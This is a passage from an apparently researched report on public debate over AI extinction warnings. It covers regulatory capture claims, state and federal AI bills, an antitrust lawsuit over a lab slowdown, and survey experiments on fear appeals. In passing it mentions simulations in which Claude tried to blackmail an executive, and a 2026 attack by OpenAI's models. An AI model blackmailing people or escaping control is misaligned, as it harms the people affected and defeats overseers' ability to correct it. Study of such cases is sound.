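The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are mainly chief executives who want the government to approve a small cartel of AI companies and protect it from startups and open-source projects. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win. He thought the big banks had won after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger than before. His firm invests in startups, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

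Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei by name that October of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He worried most about what regulation would do to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model after release, so a rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban, even if the paperwork cost little. Meta was releasing open-weight models itself, so the competitor harmed in LeCun's account could be one of the largest companies in the world.

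The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar complaint in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source developers. He added that new rules create business for anyone who sells help with complying. But Ng admitted that any one person's motives are "hard to guess", and said he usually preferred to argue about a policy's effects.

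In October 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that was damaging startups. He repeated the charge in August 2026 on the podcast he co-hosts. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that a guest, the investor Gavin Baker, had just said that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker attributed this to unnamed people he trusted, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

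In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026), who writes about monopolies, accused AI executives of engineering a panic just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. He observed that the companies were probably losing money and competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models. He first published this on 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei called for a slowdown. A week later, in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argued that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and be protected from China.

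Exempting small firms is a good answer to Andreessen and Sacks, who are concerned about those firms, but not to Doctorow, because a truce among the largest companies could save them a lot of money without restricting any small firm.

### What the companies asked for

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. This is the best evidence for Andreessen's version, since OpenAI was the clear leader at the time. A week later, OpenAI added that less capable models and open-source projects should not need a licence. This exemption would have covered most startups, but not one trying to overtake OpenAI.

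OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits poorly with Andreessen's version. In June 2023, TIME revealed that the company had told European officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony, that GPT-3, its main language model, should not count as "high-risk" under the planned AI Act merely because people could use it in risky ways. Heavy requirements for general-purpose models would have been harder on smaller developers than on OpenAI, so a company that wanted to shut out smaller competitors should have welcomed them. OpenAI seems instead to have wanted fewer rules for its own product.

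A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a better test. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans, audits and the ability to shut down any copies under the developer's control. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred, and got several of them. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

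If the capture argument were right about the industry as a whole, the big companies should have supported SB 1047. They may have sincerely preferred national rules, as OpenAI said, but they evidently did not see this law as an easy way to get rid of competitors.

The next California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It mainly requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following European rules or making an agreement with federal officials.

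Sacks made his accusation two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Amodei replied that the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. A startup whose models fall below the law's computing threshold has no duties under it. Other state AI laws apply to smaller companies, but most of them deal with matters such as discrimination, not catastrophe. Sacks's complaint about startups is therefore weak when applied to SB 53. But Anthropic gave up little by supporting the law, because it already published most of what the law required.

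In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners and proposed mandatory outside tests for those above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

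Other critics thought Anthropic had been asking for too little regulation. Amodei's earlier plan was to require transparency first and add binding rules once the risks were clearer, because laws written too early might miss the real dangers. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was far too slow for the threats he described, since even SB 53 had passed almost three years after ChatGPT launched. If Anthropic were using fear to burden its rivals, it would be expected to ask for at least as much regulation as its warnings justified, but it had asked for less.

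### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

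Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, and found it much weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described three main differences:

- *Evaluators.* They could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
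- *Blocking a model.* The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
- *State powers.* Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

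Hashim thought the draft handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the non-profits that supported the July statement by lab employees, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make getting a court order against a dangerous model even harder.

Anthropic said that the draft represented the proposals it had been making since June, but this is only partly true. In June Amodei had said that the government should authorise and inspect any private organisations that did the testing, and the draft leaves this out. The need for a court order is more consistent with his essay, which asked for protection against arbitrary or politically biased decisions.

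Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that legislators had wanted the company's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that when a company circulates a bill, people take it to be what the company is asking for. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

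The draft fits Stigler's broad idea of capture, since the regulated company was writing a law that would be easy for it to comply with. It does not fit Andreessen's narrower story of a leader that shuts out startups with heavy rules, because weak rules would help every frontier lab, including Anthropic's closest rivals. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after the company's dispute with the military, but a law shaped by it could leave the public less safe.

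So people who want regulation to prevent extinction have their own reasons to worry about regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they had thought very much about how capture could increase the risk of extinction.

### A slowdown by agreement

Amodei's September essay raised a different problem. He wanted labs to agree on limits to the rate of AI progress, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. He therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

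Amodei expected coordination to give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase could mean that no lab should lose customers by being careful, but it also fairly describes what firms get from a cartel.

Lawyers had been discussing the problem before the panic that Stoller described. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action might deter labs from useful joint work such as safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's already public models in 2025, and suggests that antitrust concerns may limit similar work on unreleased ones. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, asked the authorities for clear legal protection for cooperation on AI safety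 and cybersecurity.

Sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, and reports differ on which one the companies wanted protection for. Amodei asked for narrow protection, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

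Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent if competition makes labs careless, as Amodei believes, but a company that simply wanted less competition might also make them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed its own way to structure safety talks.

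In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers to the question from a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. For instance, the Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

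Another expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case similar to Amodei's proposal. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that competitors may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument, and without a waiver a court might refuse to consider it.

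### The subscribers' lawsuit

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Three days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

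The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They present his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement signed by lab employees. That seems to be their weakest evidence, because the signers were asking the government to act, and American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government.

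The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", does not commit SpaceXAI to any speed. Lehane's remark could be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the labs had been working on.

The plaintiffs also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He was using apocalyptic framing to oppose a slowdown, or at least one that the companies had arranged for themselves.

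### How to tell capture from sincere support

A sincere company and a cynical one might endorse the same law, so a single endorsement is weak evidence of a company's motives. The two companies' behaviour should differ more over several years and bills.

| Evidence | If the aim is to hurt competitors | If the support is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemptions for small firms | The company resists them | It accepts them where the risk is low |
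| Private lobbying | It is harder on rivals, or softer on the company, than the public proposals | It matches the public proposals |
| Cost to the company | It backs rules that it already meets | It also backs rules that would force it to change |
| Changes in the market | Support fades when the company loses its lead | Support lasts |

Anthropic's record is mixed. It favoured the exemption in SB 53, and it promised in September to admit outside evaluators before any law required it to. It also wants governments to require the same of other frontier labs, but that would only place on them a burden Anthropic had already accepted. Its private draft was softer on the company than its public proposals, and this counts against it. Anthropic has not yet had to show whether it would support strict rules while trailing its rivals.

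OpenAI has been less consistent. Altman proposed licences in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous. By September 2026 he was welcoming the idea of national safety requirements. His first change of mind fits the capture argument, because OpenAI's lead had shrunk between 2023 and 2025. But a government that opposed most AI regulation had also taken office, and he may just have been adapting to it.

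## Does talk of extinction take attention from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that warnings of extinction can do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, even if no company gains from the warnings. Its best-known version comes from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots," a paper the pause letter had cited.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They said companies were already exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was already spreading oppression and damaging the information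 ecosystem, and power was already concentrating in a few hands. They claimed the letter addressed none of these harms, which is too harsh, since its first rhetorical question is about machines filling our information channels with propaganda.

They also objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" make software sound as if it acts on its own, when its builders are accountable for it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and content moderators, to have a say. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

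In June 2023 the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords later called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that rich countries' fear of extinction can leave them "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones. AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models need governing.

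The technology writer Karl Bode was much less polite. His *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), published six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, called the press's obsession with doomsday a "misdirection" from the fact that American regulators no longer function. He complained that reporters had barely mentioned corruption or deregulation. He accepted that criminals might use AI agents to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, but saw no evidence that software was about to become aware and kill everyone. The warnings don't depend on awareness, though, because a program could do enormous damage without being conscious. Critics in 2023 said the warnings distracted from the present harms of AI, while Bode thinks they mostly distract from the failure of government.

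### The hidden premise

All these versions assume that attention is limited and that the two concerns compete for it. Attention is obviously limited, but it is less certain that the concerns compete. A frightening story about AI might take space from a story about tax policy rather than one about present harms, or it might make readers more interested in everything else about AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to the quarrel between the two camps, treats whether resources are zero-sum as one of the points in dispute.

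Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also implies that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may accept some neglect of biased software to help prevent it, while someone who thinks the chance negligible will see no reason to accept any. Evidence about whether the two issues compete for attention cannot settle this disagreement.

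The answer also depends on whose attention is at stake. A member of the public can worry about two things at once. A newspaper has limited space, but its editors can give AI more of it. Research depends on money and people, but a new cause may attract donors who would never have funded an existing one. Legislators probably face the tightest limit, because they have only so many days in session.

### Premise by premise

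In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

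- *Investment.* Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this better than fear does.
- *Executives.* They are prominent in AI policy, but executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down.
- *Companies.* Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, so present harms clearly still worry companies.
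- *Politicians.* California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024, and vetoed the one about catastrophe.

The last example is weaker than it looks. California's legislators spent months on the vetoed bill, SB 1047, and work on a bill that never becomes law is exactly the kind of distraction critics describe. Newsom also signed a different law on catastrophic risk the year after the veto.

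Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, but concede that it could distract somewhat. For example, a regulator worried about present harms might require companies to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. They also cite evidence that in 2023, as talk of extinction spread, interest in AI ethics held steady or grew and organisations working on it still received funding. Interest might have grown faster without that talk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

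### The headline experiments

The main direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

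The experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

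| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
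| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

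The existential-risk headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but produced no statistically significant drop in concern about immediate harms. That concern even rose in the first study. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, and may mean they did not take the question literally.

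The one awkward result is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third study, which should be more reliable because participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. So any distraction among those participants was small. But they were all American, so nobody has checked whether the fall in the second study came from its British half.

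The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Her claim is better because the experiments measured concern when a questionnaire asked about it. A person who had forgotten about biased hiring software would be reminded of it by the question. Asking people to name the most important problems with AI, without giving them a list, would better test what they pay attention to.

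The experiments also showed people extra headlines without taking any away, and surveys of readers cannot measure how editors and legislators divide limited space and time. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave out another story, and a legislator who holds a hearing on superintelligence has less time for one on deepfakes.

### What newspapers cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that existential risk gets a small share of the world's news coverage of AI's harms. They collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms in 16,312 articles. About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered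 existential risks, and only 1.9% covered environmental harms. The model's sorting was imperfect, and an average over almost three years can hide weeks when extinction got heavy coverage.

*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different pattern in Spanish newspapers. In six newspapers in the year after ChatGPT's launch, 27.7% of 547 statements about risk concerned "civilisation and humanity", the largest category, and 26.5% concerned individuals, the second largest. However, the first category is broad enough to include disinformation campaigns and espionage. The researchers also looked only for sentences containing the Spanish word for "risk", so they may have missed reports of algorithmic discrimination that didn't use it.

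The monthly figures are more useful because they show whether one concern grew as the other shrank. Both kinds of statement became more common in April 2023, just after the pause letter. Statements about risks to individuals rose from 9 in March to 24 in April, and those about risks to humanity reached 25. In May, statements about individuals fell to 17 while those about humanity rose to 31. García-Orosa and colleagues connect the May figures with the extinction statement, but it came out on 30 May and can explain very little of them. GPT-4 was also new that spring and may have prompted both kinds of story.

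### Researchers and donors

Research papers are split fairly evenly between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from twelve AI conferences since 2020 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. "Safety" here includes making today's models more robust, so the number of papers about extinction must be far lower.

They also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, a division they call a schism. If few researchers work across the two, safety may not be taking many established researchers from ethics, though the fields could still compete for students. But the division may be less deep than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

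Donors are much less even-handed. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to it in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its announcement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, jobs, education, culture and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to safety in 2026.

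The funding gap does not prove that one field took money from the other. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so its AI grants may compete mainly with its spending on the others. The categories also overlap. The same bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million in 2026 under a programme that includes AI's effects on young people. Still, the difference in the number of jobs may influence which field students choose.

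### What legislators work on

American states pass many more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts over 100 AI laws enacted in the current term by 1 July 2026, spread across more than half the states. Legislators in 34 states introduced almost 100 bills on chatbots alone, and at least a dozen became law. Illinois became only the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by the startup group Engine.

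In 2025 the largest group of state AI bills, a fifth of the total, concerned governments' own use of AI, and legislators otherwise concentrated on harms that are easy to see and enforce against, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*. Counting bills is a crude way to measure attention, since one difficult bill can take more time than ten easy ones. Still, talk of extinction does not appear to have pushed present harms off the states' agenda. Brennen describes attempts by the Trump administration and members of Congress to stop states from passing AI laws at all, which are a more direct obstacle to addressing those harms.

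### Where the two concerns still compete

This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower version of the argument. Even if total attention to AI can grow, a summit has one agenda and a news story quotes only a few people. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this because international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, but it left less time for other subjects. That month Spanish newspapers published more statements about risks to humanity than in any other month of the year. Over the whole year, companies made up 21.5% of the voices on AI risk in those newspapers and non-governmental organisations 3.8%. Companies might have dominated even without talk of extinction, as they do in other industries, but these figures fit the complaint that the people most affected by AI have little say.

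The experiments also don't address Gebru and colleagues' complaint about responsibility. After reading about uncontrollable machines, people may worry about bias as much as before but become less inclined to blame the company that built the machines. Researchers could test this by showing people the same headlines and asking who is responsible when an AI system does harm.

Competition for attention is most serious in Congress, which passes far fewer laws than the states. The main AI bill before it in autumn 2026 concerned frontier models. A law limited to those models would not cover a small program that rejects job applicants because of their race. If Congress then considered AI dealt with, those applicants might wait years for a law that did. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones.

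Legislators could avoid much of this conflict by writing broader laws. Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps support many of the same policies. Making companies disclose their training data, as Gebru and colleagues wanted, could help outsiders look for both racial bias and material on biological weapons.

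## Do the warnings change what the public thinks?

Both the campaigners who write the warnings and the critics who call talk of extinction a distraction assume that such talk influences people. In a survey, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did make people rate AI as slightly more capable of catastrophe. That is far short of what campaigners want, which is for voters to care enough to press for new laws.

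### What makes fear persuasive

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential account of how they work, in which people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They lose interest if it seems trivial or remote, but if it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both act against the danger. The rest try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

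An experiment at Yale in 1965 shows why it matters whether a warning tells people how to respond. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some gruesome and some mild. Students who got the gruesome ones said they were keener to get vaccinated, but were not much more likely to go. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre and a request to plan a visit. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of the students who received only a warning.

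*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical recipient ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message described an effective response, when it presented the threat as severe and likely to affect the audience, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit.

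By these standards, the 2023 extinction statement is a poor fear appeal to the public, because it describes an extremely severe threat and gives ordinary readers nothing to do. This may not have mattered to its organisers, who were mainly addressing experts and leaders. The pause letter proposes a remedy, but only labs and governments could carry it out. Team Human comes closest to meeting the standards, because it asks each visitor for one signature. But results from health campaigns may not carry over to AI, because a tetanus vaccination protects a student straight away, whereas signing a petition about AI makes the signer no safer unless several governments act on it.

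### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues ran a survey for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) to learn which warnings about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling.

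Messages about jobs scored best on average, those about children did well most consistently, and those about existential risk scored worst. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still be persuasive. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner could write. One line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" pulled the mental health average down sharply. Without that line, respondents chose mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Unlucky wording could have lowered the average for existential risk too.

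Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the result was poor because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The explanation about death fits their results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did moderately well, and participants in focus groups on children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation, since most people know someone who has lost a job but have no experience of superintelligence.

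If that explanation is right, the ranking could change. The test took place nine months before the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

Campaigners have reason to be cautious about the jobs theme despite its success. People in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. None of the six themes resembles the safety-engineering version of the warning in this report's opening example, so the test doesn't show how a calm message about unmet technical standards would do.

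### Reading about doomsday

In 2025 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in *Science Communication* that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) cited that work when they designed a larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether descriptions that make AI sound human, such as a claim that nobody understands how models "think", change people's views of it. These descriptions made little or no difference.

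To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers had another group read a "Doomsday" packet of openly alarming texts. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The participants were Americans without a background in computer science, recruited online between January and May 2026. They answered questions about AI, read their packet, passed a comprehension test and answered more questions. After exclusions, 97 people had read the Doomsday packet and 718 had read one of four neutral packets.

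People who read the doomsday text became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with their average rating falling from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues calculated that the result for society was about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37 for safety testing.

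There is a complication. The question about society was the same before and after, but the questions about safety testing and loss of control were different, to avoid repetition. A change in the average could therefore come from the questions. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, but the readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions and can serve as a rough control group:

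| Packet | Readers | View of AI's effect on society | Faith in safety testing | Agreement that humans may lose control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
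| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |

Faith in safety testing rose in all four neutral groups, so the Doomsday packet seems to have lowered it by about half a point, more than the raw fall of a third. In the last column, on losing control, agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to agree with. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14, so the packet may have left them more worried about losing control than they would have been otherwise. The neutral packets are not a perfect comparison, however, because the ones on language models included an upbeat product announcement from OpenAI.

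The study also bears on the complaint by Gebru and colleagues that talk of powerful digital minds draws blame away from the companies that build them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The evidence moderately favoured no change in how Doomsday readers ranked developers. With 97 people, the study can't settle the matter, but the result counts slightly against the complaint.

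The participants had just read three alarming articles and taken a quiz on them, which few voters will ever do. Nobody followed up a month later to see whether the effect had lasted. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than the country as a whole.

### An evening at Harvard

Opinions also shifted at a public event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after.

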